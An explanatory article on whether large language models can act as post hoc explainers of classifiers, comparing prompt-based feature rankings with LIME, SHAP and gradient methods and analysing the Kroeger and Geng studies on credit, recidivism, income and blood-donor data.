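# Language models as in-context explainers of other predictive models, compared with post hoc explainers

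## Explaining a classifier after training, and learning from examples in a prompt

A lender might use a machine learning model to predict the probability that a loan applicant will default. The model can predict well without showing how it arrived at that probability. Post hoc explainers take a trained model and one of its predictions, and score each input feature by how much it mattered to that prediction. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models for this. The language model is given a few of the other model's inputs and outputs in its prompt, and then names the features that drove a prediction.

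Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, trained one such lending model on loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The borrower with the highest predicted risk in the training data had borrowed $16,000 for a small business, to be repaid in 60 monthly payments. The borrower owned a home, earned $40,000 a year, had a credit score of at least 765 and had no delinquencies in the past two years, but also had $102,318 of revolving debt and seven credit inquiries in six months. Explaining the prediction means identifying which of the model's 24 inputs, such as these, raised it.

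Two American statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to give reasons for certain credit decisions. But nobody can find a reason by reading through hundreds of decision trees, and an outside auditor may not have access to the trees. Such a model is usually called a black box, meaning that an observer can give it inputs and see its outputs, and assumes nothing else about it. For the small-business borrower, Geng and colleagues used SHAP, an established post hoc explainer, which ranked loan purpose first, followed by revolving balance, annual income and the number of recent inquiries.

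### How the established explainers score features

SHAP produces a local feature attribution, which explains a single prediction. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) illustrates the difference between global and local explanations with a spam filter. A global explanation lists the words that matter across all emails, such as "free" and "winner", while a local one picks out the phrase "claim your prize" in the email at hand. The black box is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability $f(x)$, and the attribution assigns one number to each feature. The number's sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the probability, and its size shows how strongly. Features are normally ranked by size, ignoring the sign.

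Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Its premise is that even a very crooked function looks roughly straight from close up. LIME first makes perturbations, which are altered copies $z$ of the input: for a text it deletes random words, and for a table of numbers it can add a little random noise. It runs the black box on every copy. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original,

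$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z')]^2,$$

where $z'$ is a simplified description of the copy, such as a list of the words that remain. To keep the result readable, LIME allows only a limited number of features into $g$. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the black box bends sharply even near $x$, no linear model may describe it faithfully there.

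SHAP starts from a problem in cooperative game theory, that of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the black box knowing only the features in the set $S$, a "coalition", with typical values from the data standing in for the rest. The attribution of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all coalitions that it could join:

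$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the full set of features.

A made-up example with two features shows how the formula works. Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.10. Knowing only the loan's purpose raises it to 0.20, knowing only the debt raises it to 0.15, and knowing both raises it to 0.40. Purpose adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after debt, so its attribution is the mean, 0.175. Debt adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after purpose, so its attribution is 0.125. The two attributions sum to 0.30, which is exactly the difference between this borrower's predicted risk and the average. SHAP values always sum to this difference, but LIME's coefficients generally do not.

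The trouble is the number of coalitions. With 24 features there are almost 17 million. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, Kernel SHAP, is a regression much like LIME's. They proved that if a coalition of $s$ features out of $M$ gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

the coefficients of the regression are the SHAP values. A sample of coalitions then gives an approximation.

LIME and SHAP can rank the same model's features differently even when both work correctly, because they measure different things. SHAP measures how far a feature's value moves a particular prediction from the average prediction. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, so even a heavily weighted feature scores zero when its value is average. LIME, when fitted to small changes in the raw values, measures how sensitive the prediction is to each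 feature, and for the same model it returns approximately $w_i$.

Gradient methods also measure sensitivity, but they use calculus instead of trial and error. The plain gradient is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. Gradients can jump about between neighbouring inputs, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the input with slight noise. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight path from a baseline input $b$, often all zeros, to $x$, and in its standard form multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

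$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Gradient-times-input is the cheap relative: $x_i\cdot\partial f/\partial x_i$, with no averaging.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for post hoc explainers, separates the two families by what they require. LIME and SHAP query the black box repeatedly without access to its internals. The gradient methods need the model's derivatives, which in practice means having the model itself, and a decision tree has no useful derivatives. To compare computation, the table gives the settings from *In-Context Explainers*, in which Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) ran all six methods alongside language models from OpenAI's GPT family. The single evaluation listed for the two simplest methods follows from their definitions.

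| Method | Access to the black box | Evaluations per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | outputs | 1,000 (16 in a reduced version) |
| SHAP | outputs | 500 |
| Gradient | derivatives | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | derivatives | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives | 50 |
| Gradient-times-input | derivatives | 1 |

Kroeger and colleagues switched off the final multiplication in Integrated Gradients, so their version is an average gradient and belongs with the sensitivity measures.

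### Why a prompt might do the same work

A large language model continues text. In-context learning is its ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Two lines are enough to show it:

```
hot: cold
tall:
```

A capable model will continue with "short". No instruction mentions opposites, and nobody has retrained anything. The first line supplied the task.

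The examples in a prompt can also be records of a classifier's behaviour instead of word pairs. One line might state that income rose by 0.3, debt fell by 0.1 and the predicted class flipped. After a number of such lines, the prompt ends with a question about which features matter most. Kroeger and colleagues followed the reasoning behind LIME, that if the black box is nearly linear around one input, a modest number of perturbations should show which features move the output. A language model that is good at finding patterns in its prompt might find this one.

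They thought the attempt was worthwhile for several reasons. They wanted to see how well a language model could do with only 16 samples, since explainers that draw many samples can be slow. The language model would not need access to the black box's weights or any training of its own. It could also reply in sentences, which they thought practitioners would find more coherent than a column of coefficients.

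Unlike gradient methods, a language model needs no access to the classifier's internals, but LIME and SHAP also work from outputs alone. The value of using fewer queries depends on how much time or money each one takes. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, on a laptop in 2016, needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. For a large image classifier it took about ten minutes. A method that needs only 16 queries would help with the image classifier but make little difference for the forest, especially since calling the language model also takes time and money. The remaining advantage is that a language model explains predictions in sentences, which no established explainer does by itself, though those sentences may not be true of the black box.

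### Inferring, guessing and restating

People use "explain" for several things a language model might do with a classifier, which differ in what the prompt contains.

In the first experiments, the language model had to infer which features were important from a prompt listing perturbations and the black box's responses to them. Kroeger and colleagues replaced the feature names in their tabular data with letters (A, B, C and so on), so any knowledge of credit the model had from training would not help it choose between features.

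One of Geng and colleagues' prompts instead has the language model guess from feature names. It gives the model the borrower's 24 named values and the predicted probability of default, and asks it to act as a credit analyst and say which features most likely contributed. The prompt contains no perturbations. Apart from the probability, the only information about the black box is its type, "XGBoost" or "Logistic Regression". Suppose two lenders each had an XGBoost model, and both models gave our small-business borrower the same probability, one because of the debt and the other because of the loan's purpose. The two prompts would be identical, so the language model's answer could not reflect the difference. The answer might still be right if the black box happens to weigh features the way credit textbooks do.

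Restating requires the least from the language model, because another method, such as SHAP, has already computed the ranking and the prompt includes it. Geng and colleagues instruct the model to copy the list exactly and not to reorder features based on its knowledge of credit. The model can still be useful, for instance in turning the ranking into a readable letter, but the explanation itself comes from the other method.

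Some prompts combine these jobs. Geng and colleagues also tried adding two other borrowers with their finished rankings, which gives the model examples to use in its guess. The research literature also conflates the jobs. Geng and colleagues describe the earlier work of Kroeger and colleagues as a test of whether language models can reproduce rankings. That description fits one of the earlier prompts, which supplies examples of an explainer's rankings and asks for another, but it doesn't fit the perturbation prompts, which contain no ranking to reproduce. A high score in one job is therefore poor evidence about the others, and a claim that language models "can explain" classifiers means little unless we know which job the prompt set.

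### Faithful and plausible explanations

A guess about the black box can be convincing but wrong, so it is important to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the black box does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful to it. They ask instead for the weaker property of local fidelity, which means that the explanation must match how the model behaves near the input being explained. In their best-known example, they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either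 subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was informative because it revealed that the classifier's high accuracy depended on an accident of the data. A list of religious words would have been more plausible but less faithful, and it would not have helped anyone decide whether to rely on the classifier.

Knowledge of the subject can also make a faithful explanation look wrong. Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which the correct label depends on features A and B, while features C and D are correlated with them. A model trained on these data may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. The faithful explanation then names C and D, but someone who knows how the world works would mark it wrong. This is a particular risk when a language model is the explainer, because it starts with a lot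 of information about the world and none about the model it is explaining.

### Measuring faithfulness

Two of the four measures that recur in the experiments, feature agreement (FA) and rank agreement (RA), compare an explanation with a reference ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, devised them after interviewing 25 data scientists about what it means for two explainers to disagree. All but one thought that raw scores from different explainers are not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are different quantities. Instead, 21 of them compared the sets of top features, and 18 compared the order of those features.

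Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of the $k$ most important features according to explanations $a$ and $b$, and let $r_a(s)$ and $r_b(s)$ be the positions of feature $s$ in the two rankings. Then

$$\mathrm{FA}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k},\qquad \mathrm{RA}=\frac{|\{s\in T_a\cap T_b : r_a(s)=r_b(s)\}|}{k}.$$

FA and RA both run from 0 to 1. For the small-business borrower, SHAP ranked loan purpose first, followed by revolving balance, annual income and recent inquiries. A language model might instead return loan purpose, annual income, interest rate and revolving balance, in that order. With $k=4$, the lists share three features, so FA is 3/4, or 0.75. Only loan purpose holds the same position in both, so RA is 1/4, or 0.25. Four features drawn at random from the 24 would score about 0.17 on FA and 0.04 on RA on average.

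Feature agreement (FA) and rank agreement (RA) are only as reliable as the reference explanation they use. Kroeger and colleagues used them where the black box was a logistic regression, whose coefficients can serve as the reference. A neural network has no such coefficients, so there they used two measures from OpenXAI that test an explanation against the black box itself: the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU).

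To compute PGI, one adds small random noise to the $k$ features that the explanation calls most important, holds all the others fixed, and records how far the predicted probability moves. PGU does the reverse: it holds the top $k$ fixed and disturbs the rest. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{PGI}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise on top }k}\,|f(x)-f(x')|,\qquad \mathrm{PGU}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise on the rest}}\,|f(x)-f(x')|,$$

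where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noisy copies $x'$, of which Kroeger and colleagues drew 10,000 per input. If the explanation has found the right features, disturbing them should matter a good deal and disturbing the others should matter little, so a high PGI and a low PGU are good. For text, where adding noise to a word makes no sense, they removed words instead.

Unlike FA and RA, the prediction gaps have no fixed maximum that applies across models. On logistic regressions, the plain gradient had a PGI of 0.042 for a dataset of blood donors and 0.221 for a dataset of incomes, although it matched the reference ranking perfectly or almost perfectly on both. The PGIs differ because perturbing the inputs changes the income model's output more. A PGI is therefore informative only when compared with the PGI of another explainer on the same black box and the same data.

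## Four ways to prompt a language model for feature importance

In *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (October 2023), Kroeger, Ley and colleagues kept LIME's perturbations and its queries to the black box but gave the results to a language model instead of a regression. This version, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop, contains four prompts. The July 2024 version, *In-Context Explainers*, contains three, with new names and a change of format that makes two of them easier to compare.

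### From a classifier to a page of text

To explain the prediction for an input $x$, Kroeger and colleagues first make 10,000 perturbed copies of it. Each copy is

$$x'=x+\delta,\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma=0.1,$$

which means that every feature gets its own random nudge, usually smaller than 0.1 and only about one time in twenty larger than 0.2.

They add the noise to every feature, regardless of what it represents. One of their datasets, Recidivism, comes from records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published. One perturbed record has 1.012 as its fourth feature. In the unperturbed records they print, this feature is always exactly 0 or 1, so it is presumably a yes-or-no fact about the defendant, and no defendant could have a value of 1.012. This matters little for the logistic regressions and neural networks they tested, which generally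 respond to small changes in any input. It would matter for a tree-based model like the lender's XGBoost, because a tree usually splits a yes-or-no feature halfway between 0 and 1. Noise this small would almost never change the model's answer, so the feature would look unimportant even if the model relied on it heavily.

Next, the black box computes a probability for each copy, but the prompts contain only the resulting class, 0 or 1. If the original probability was 0.49, a copy that raises it to 0.51 gets the same label in the prompt as one that raises it to 0.90. LIME uses more information because it fits its linear model to the probabilities.

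Kroeger and colleagues selected 16 of the 10,000 copies for the prompt because the full set would have been too long for the language models of 2023, and they also expected a model to do worse with a longer prompt. They selected either random copies within each class or the copies on which the black box was most confident, taking the same number from each class where possible. Both methods require the black box to classify the whole pool first, so putting fewer rows in the prompt does not reduce the number of queries.

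An even split also requires the noise to move some copies across the boundary between the classes. If $x$ is so far from the boundary that all 10,000 copies have the same label as $x$, no selection of rows can show which features matter.

A script then writes each selected copy as text. With the last three features left out, the defendant's record becomes:

```
Input: A = 0.058, B = 0.632, C = -0.015, ...
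Output: 0
```

The prompt replaces the feature names with letters and omits the subject of the data, the units and the type of black box. It describes the black box only as a two-class model that predicts from six features. However, Kroeger and colleagues noticed that the language model tended to rank two features alphabetically when they were about equally important.

They sent the prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. For the main experiments they set the temperature, which controls how randomly each word is chosen, to zero. A script then took the ranking from the last line of the reply, so most of the prompts tell the language model to put its answer there, and two of them forbid anything else on that line.

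The faithfulness scores therefore measure only the short list of letters in each reply. The script ignores the rest of the text, although one attraction of a language model was that it could produce explanations in sentences. A reply with a correct list gets full marks even if the argument before it is mistaken.

Sometimes the last line was unusable because the language model ignored the format or wrote that it lacked the information to answer. In the 2024 version, Kroeger and colleagues counted these failures. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed on 18% of the inputs for a logistic regression trained on Adult, a dataset of incomes with 13 features. It never failed on Blood, the dataset of blood donors, which has four features. Some refusals may have been reasonable, since the rows may not contain enough information to answer, but the scoring gives no credit for them.

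### The perturbation prompt and the prediction prompt

The perturbation prompt has four parts. It starts with a short context, which describes the classifier as above and lists the letters, followed by the selected rows. The third part is the question of which five features (four for Blood) appear most important in determining the model's prediction. The last part is instructions for the language model to think, explain its reasoning and finish with the ranked list.

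The printed template does not include $x$ itself. The language model gets only labeled points around the defendant and has to work out from them what separates the points labeled 0 from those labeled 1.

Kroeger and colleagues expected this to work because they assumed, as LIME does, that the black box is nearly linear close to $x$. The boundary between the two classes is then nearly straight there, so there are weights $w_i$ and a threshold $c$ such that a nearby copy falls in class 1 whenever

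$$w_1x'_1+w_2x'_2+\dots+w_dx'_d>c.$$

The important features are those with the largest weights, ignoring sign. Each row gives some information about the weights because it shows which side of the boundary one point falls on. With enough rows, a model that is good at finding patterns should be able to tell which weights are large. LIME would run a regression on the rows, but the perturbation prompt leaves the choice of procedure to the language model.

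The prediction prompt uses the same context and kind of rows, then adds one more input with its output left blank. The language model has to estimate the missing output before it ranks the features. This is closer to the usual form of in-context learning, in which a prompt gives some solved cases and then an unsolved one. Kroeger and colleagues wanted to know whether the language model could learn the classification task from the rows and, if so, whether it would identify the important features in the process.

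The paper scores the rankings from this prompt but doesn't report the accuracy of the language model's predictions. We therefore can't tell whether the language model learned the task, or whether the good rankings came from the cases it predicted correctly, which was the idea behind the prompt.

It is also unclear which model's decision the answer explains. Suppose the black box puts a defendant in class 1 and the language model predicts class 0. If the language model then names the features behind its own prediction, it is explaining a prediction the black box did not make. The ranking could still be right, because if the black box has a linear decision boundary, the same weights matter on both sides. But then the prediction step has contributed nothing, and the perturbation prompt would have worked just as well.

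Kroeger and colleagues describe the final input in the printed template as the test sample, $x$. But its fourth feature is 1.003 and two others that should be 0 or 1 are −0.123 and −0.068, so it looks like another perturbed copy. If the actual prompts were built like the printed one, the language model was predicting the output for a perturbed version of the defendant's data.

### The instruction prompt

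The instruction prompt differs from the perturbation prompt in two ways. It gives changes instead of raw values, and it dictates the analysis.

The first rows of the prediction and instruction templates appear to record the same perturbed defendant, so the change of format is easy to see. The last line of this table is the difference between the other two.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
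| Raw values | 0.192 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 1.007 | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Changes from the original | −0.217 | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 0.025 | −1 |
| Implied original | 0.409 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |

D barely changed, from 1 to 1.007, although its value in the raw row looks large. A changed much more, falling by 0.217, and the black box's prediction changed from class 1 to class 0. To identify these changes from raw rows, the language model would have to find the centre of the cloud and subtract it from every row. Kroeger and colleagues did the subtraction in advance so that the language model only had to relate changes in the inputs to changes in the output.

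The prompt requires the language model to analyse the features in alphabetical order, starting with A. For each feature, the model must compare the rows in which the feature rose with those in which it fell, and explain how the difference relates to the output. It then rates the feature's importance from 0 to 100 and adds it to a running rank of the features covered so far, from most to least important. In the prompt's example, the model decides between BA and AB after analysing B. It writes the complete ranking on the last line.

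Four made-up rows show what it takes to follow these directions. An output of 1 means the class changed, and 0 means it stayed the same.

| Copy | A | B | C | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

A rose in both rows where the class changed and fell in both rows where it didn't, so it might get a rating of 90. The running rank is A. B rose once with a change of class and once without, so it gets perhaps 15, and the rank becomes AB. C fell in both rows where the class changed and rose in the other two. This pattern is as regular as A's but in the opposite direction, and the changes are a little smaller, so 80 would be a fair rating. C goes between A and B, which makes the final ranking ACB.

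Kroeger and colleagues included the running rank to prevent ties. Without it, the language model might call A and C both "very important" and list them in an arbitrary order. It probably also helps that a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, because by the time it reaches C, it has already written its findings on A and B and can compare C with them.

The directions also tell the language model to give equal emphasis to positive and negative correlations. In the made-up rows, that prevents it from ranking C lower just because an increase in C makes a change of class less likely. The same sentence tells it to avoid "focusing only on absolute values", even though the reference ranking ignores the signs of the weights. The phrase probably means that a large change in a feature's value doesn't make the feature important unless the output changes with it, because the perturbations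 are random.

Language models do make this mistake, and Kroeger and colleagues print an example in the 2024 version of their paper. Given a plain perturbation prompt about the Adult data, the language model first declines to rank the features without a proper statistical analysis. It then guesses D, F, G, J, K, based on the size of the changes in the features. The correct ranking begins D, C, I, E, F.

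Another instruction forbids general methodologies and suggestions of tools. It may be there to prevent replies like a second one about the Adult data, in which the language model, which was meant to replace methods such as SHAP, recommends permutation importance, partial dependence plots or SHAP for a more accurate answer.

Kroeger and colleagues hoped that spelling out the steps would make the analysis more structured and consistent, and the rankings therefore more faithful. But their 2023 templates can't show how much the steps contribute. If the instruction prompt beats the perturbation prompt, the improvement might come from the running rank or just from the subtraction.

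### The explanation prompt

The first three prompts make the language model infer something from the black box's behaviour near $x$. The explanation prompt instead gives a few records without perturbations, each with the black box's output and a feature ranking from a post hoc explainer. It then gives a new record and its output and ends with "Explanation:", and the language model continues the text.

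To build the prompt, Kroeger and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data. They pick records from it at random, run the black box on them, and run an explainer such as LIME on the results. Four records were enough in their main experiments. In the printed template, one defendant has 0.172 for A, 1 for D and 0 for the other features, and the ranking is A, C, B, F, D, E. The next defendant has small values for A, B and C and 1 for F, and the ranking is A, B, C, E, F, D. The template has no context, question or instructions, not even a note that the letters after "Explanation" are in order of importance.

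The researchers thought a language model might learn from examples in its prompt to rank features as LIME does, which would save computation. In their experiments, LIME evaluated the black box 1,000 times per explanation, so four examples required 4,000 evaluations. If the same four examples were reused for a thousand new defendants, the black box would need to classify each defendant only once, and LIME would not have to run again.

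The explanation prompt achieves this saving but loses information. Its four records lie far apart, and it contains nothing about how the black box behaves around the new one. Suppose the black box uses feature B only for a small group of defendants. If none of the four examples comes from that group, the prompt contains no evidence that B matters. A perturbation prompt for a defendant in the group could reveal that it does. The explanation prompt also carries over the explainer's faults, because its examples present the explainer's rankings as the right answers.

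### Three prompts in 2024

In the July 2024 version, Kroeger and colleagues regrouped the prompts by what they supply. ICL stands for in-context learning.

| 2024 name | Short form | What it supplies | 2023 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb ICL | P-ICL | perturbations and outputs | perturbation prompt |
| Perturb+Guide ICL | PG-ICL | the same, with guidance on how to analyse them | instruction prompt |
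| Explain ICL | E-ICL | records with an explainer's rankings | explanation prompt |

The prediction prompt is missing from this scheme, and the text no longer discusses it, but its name remains in the main table of results on tabular data. The caption lists Perturb ICL and Perturb+Guide ICL, while the row where Perturb ICL should be is still labeled "Prediction-based ICL". The scores in that row for Blood differ from those of the prediction prompt in 2023, so the row most likely contains the Perturb ICL results under an old name, and a reader who trusts the label would credit the wrong prompt.

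The more useful revision made changes from the original input the default format for both P-ICL and PG-ICL. To match, the plain prompt's context now describes the rows as changes with respect to a given instance, and its question is which features are "driving the output". Because both prompts now use the same row format, a difference between their scores is better evidence about the effect of the guidance than it was in 2023. The 2024 version also extends the method to text by deleting words instead of adding noise.

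### Sixteen perturbations of a blood donor

Kroeger and colleagues print several complete prompts and the replies to them. The easiest to check by hand is a P-ICL prompt about a blood donor. Each of its 16 rows lists the changes in four features, A to D, and the change in the output. The black box is a logistic regression, so its weights give a reference ranking of A, C, B, D. The language model gave the same ranking.

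There is a simple way to see whether the rows support the answer. For each feature, take its average change over the rows where the class changed, and subtract its average over the rows where the class stayed the same:

$$\Delta_i=\operatorname{mean}(\delta_i\mid\text{class changed})-\operatorname{mean}(\delta_i\mid\text{class unchanged}).$$

If a feature is unrelated to the output, its two averages should be about equal and $\Delta_i$ close to zero. Its average will be higher in the first group if it pushes the black box towards a change of class, and lower if it pushes the other way. In the made-up rows above, A averages 0.15 in the first group and −0.20 in the second, a difference of 0.35. The differences for B and C are −0.05 and −0.25. Ranked by absolute value, the order is again A, C, B.

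For the blood donor, the differences come out as follows, again ignoring signs.

| Feature | All 16 rows | Without rows 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The first column counts rows 4 and 9 as changes of class, as a split of eight and eight requires. Adding those two rows lowers the difference for C from 0.36 to 0.34 and breaks the tie between B and D.

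So the rows strongly support ranking A first and C second. The gaps are surprisingly wide for noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and they are this wide because of how the rows were selected. The evidence for ranking B above D is much weaker. The language model got that order right too, but it is also alphabetical, so a model that found no difference between B and D could have given the same answer. Only ranking C above B required some reading of the data.

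Subtracting averages in a spreadsheet gives the same ranking from the same rows. The correct reply is evidence that a language model can find a clear linear pattern in 16 rows of numbers, and subtracting averages is a natural baseline to compare it with, alongside LIME.

Another Blood example shows how such a reading can go wrong. This donor started in class 1, so an output of −1 means that the class changed. The language model writes that the output tends to decrease when C decreases and to stay the same when C increases, and concludes that C "also has a strong influence". It finds no consistent effect for D and rates it weaker than the other three. Both judgements agree with the weights of the logistic regression, but the final answer, A, B, C, D, puts B and C in the wrong order.

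The method the language model describes uses only the direction in which each feature changes. It doesn't distinguish a feature that falls by 0.30 whenever the class changes from one that falls by 0.10, although the first probably has the larger weight. Direction was enough to rank D last, but to rank C above B, the language model needed to compare the sizes of their changes, and its remarks on C don't compare it with B.

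## What sixteen selected perturbations reveal about a classifier

Subtracting averages ranked the blood donor's four features correctly because the two classes lay far apart in the 16 rows. To do as well on other black boxes, a language model must be able to find a statistical relationship among numbers in its prompt, and the rows must contain that relationship clearly enough. Researchers have studied this ability in experiments. How clear the relationship is depends mostly on the rule that selects the rows, as a short calculation shows.

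### Regression inside a prompt

The cleanest experiments use small transformers, which have the same architecture as large language models but are trained from scratch on one kind of problem. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on prompts that listed inputs and outputs of a random linear function, then an input without its output. On new linear functions, the networks predicted the missing output about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer's layers can perform a form of least squares, and found signs that the later layers of trained networks encode the function's weights.

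That makes it plausible that GPT-4 could do regression in a prompt, but doesn't show that it can. The small networks were trained on exactly this problem, while GPT-4 was trained mainly on text. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It tested general language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, by giving them numerical examples as text, with no further training. Their predictions rivalled those of standard methods such as random forests, and were sometimes better.

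All these experiments scored predictions, but a perturbation prompt requires the model to rank the features. A model might predict well without being able to report which inputs its prediction depended on. Akyürek and colleagues had to use a separate tool to look for the weights inside the network, and nobody can do that with GPT-4 through OpenAI's API.

The perturbation prompt is easier than ordinary regression in another respect. If income and debt rise together in a dataset, a regression has to separate their effects on the output. Kroeger and colleagues add independent noise of the same size to every feature, so the features move together only by chance, and comparing each feature's average in the two classes is enough. For the 13 features of the Adult data, that means reading 208 numbers and taking 26 averages, which is tedious but not difficult.

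### Why the two classes lie so far apart

The 2024 prompts contain the perturbed copies on which the black box was most confident. Neither version of the paper analyzes how this selection affects the rows. The calculation below assumes that the black box is a logistic regression with weights $w$, the noise $\delta$ is independent across features with standard deviation 0.1, and at least eight of the 10,000 copies fall in each class.

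Any perturbation consists of a part that points along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along $w$ affects the output, so the copies with the most confident predictions are those that moved furthest along $w$ in either direction. The part at right angles is still random noise, and its average is zero. If we know that a copy has $w\cdot\delta=t$, its expected perturbation is therefore

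$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid w\cdot\delta=t]=\frac{t\,w}{|w|^2}.$$

In copies with extreme outputs, each feature has shifted, on average, in proportion to its weight. Selecting these copies therefore gives rows that are noisy estimates of the relative weights.

Among 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the eight largest average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the eight smallest are as far below it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages of the two classes should differ by about $2\times3.4\times0.1=0.68$ along $w$. Feature $i$ gets a share of this difference equal to $w_i/|w|$. Each feature's difference also has a chance error of about

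$$0.1\times\sqrt{\tfrac18+\tfrac18}=0.05.$$

We can check this with the blood donor's rows. Combining the four differences by Pythagoras' theorem gives a total length of 0.685, compared with a prediction of 0.69 after allowing for chance errors. Along the direction given by the averages, all 16 copies lie between 3.1 and 4.1 standard deviations from the original. Only about one random copy in 370 would lie more than 3 away, so this prompt almost certainly didn't use the random selection rule that the 2023 version of the paper also describes.

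If the original input lies on the boundary between the classes, choosing eight copies at random from each class gives an expected difference of only 0.16, with the same chance error of 0.05. Matching the precision of 16 selected copies would take about 290 random ones. In the blood donor example, selecting the copies had therefore completed most of the statistical analysis before the language model read the data.

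In 2023, Kroeger and colleagues described their logistic regression as having one layer of size 16, listed among the hidden layers, which casts doubt on the assumption that the black box is linear. A model with a hidden layer like that would be a small neural network, without a single set of weights to use as a reference. But the published scores suggest that the description is imprecise. On three of the four datasets, the plain gradient matched the reference order of the top three features for all 100 test inputs, which would be surprising if the gradients varied from one input to the next.

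### Finding the important features without the outputs

The selection also makes correct answers harder to interpret. A copy is extreme only if an important feature has changed a lot, so that feature's values are large in the selected rows for both classes. An irrelevant feature changes by 0.08 on average, as in any random copy.

For the blood donor, the average sizes of the changes, ignoring signs, are as follows.

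| Feature | Average size of change |
|---|---|
| A | 0.29 |
| C | 0.17 |
| B | 0.10 |
| D | 0.08 |

This ranking, A, C, B, D, is correct, and it would be the same if every output were deleted from the prompt. The gap between B and D is small enough to be luck, though.

The same thing happens with the Adult data. In the two prompts that Kroeger and colleagues print, feature D, which has the largest weight, changes by at least 0.235 in every row that shows its value. Unselected noise is rarely that large. This also explains how the language model got D right in the reply where it guessed from the size of the changes. That method is unsound for random perturbations, but it worked here because these had been selected.

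So a correct ranking does not show that the language model related inputs to outputs. A simple test would be to shuffle the outputs among the 16 rows. A model that relies on the relationship should no longer produce the correct ranking, whereas one that picks out large numbers would give much the same answer. Kroeger and colleagues varied the format and number of rows, the wording of the prompt and the language model, but they did not report this test. Showing randomly selected rows would also remove the clue, but the signal would be much weaker.

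### The limits of sixteen rows

Even with selection, 16 rows are much more useful for identifying strong features than for ranking weak ones. The total difference is fixed at 0.68 and divided among the features. Suppose one of 13 features has a weight equal to 95% of the length of $w$. Its difference will be about 0.65, thirteen times the chance error. The other twelve will have differences of about 0.06 on average, barely more than the chance error, so their order in the rows will be largely due to chance.

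The Adult data look much like this. In one of the printed prompts, the reference ranking begins D, C, I, E, F, A, and the language model answered D, C, A, E, F. Averaging over 11 of the printed rows gives these differences between the classes, again ignoring signs:

| Feature | Difference | Position in the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.66 | 1 |
| E | 0.15 | 4 |
| A | 0.12 | 6 |
| F | 0.11 | 5 |
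| C | 0.10 | 2 |
| I | 0.09 | 3 |

With 11 rows, the chance error is about 0.06, so D clearly stands out and the other five are practically tied. The language model made one mistake, including A instead of I. This may be weak evidence about its ability to read data, because the rows slightly favour A. Even a better reader would have needed more rows, or more information in each row, to avoid the mistake.

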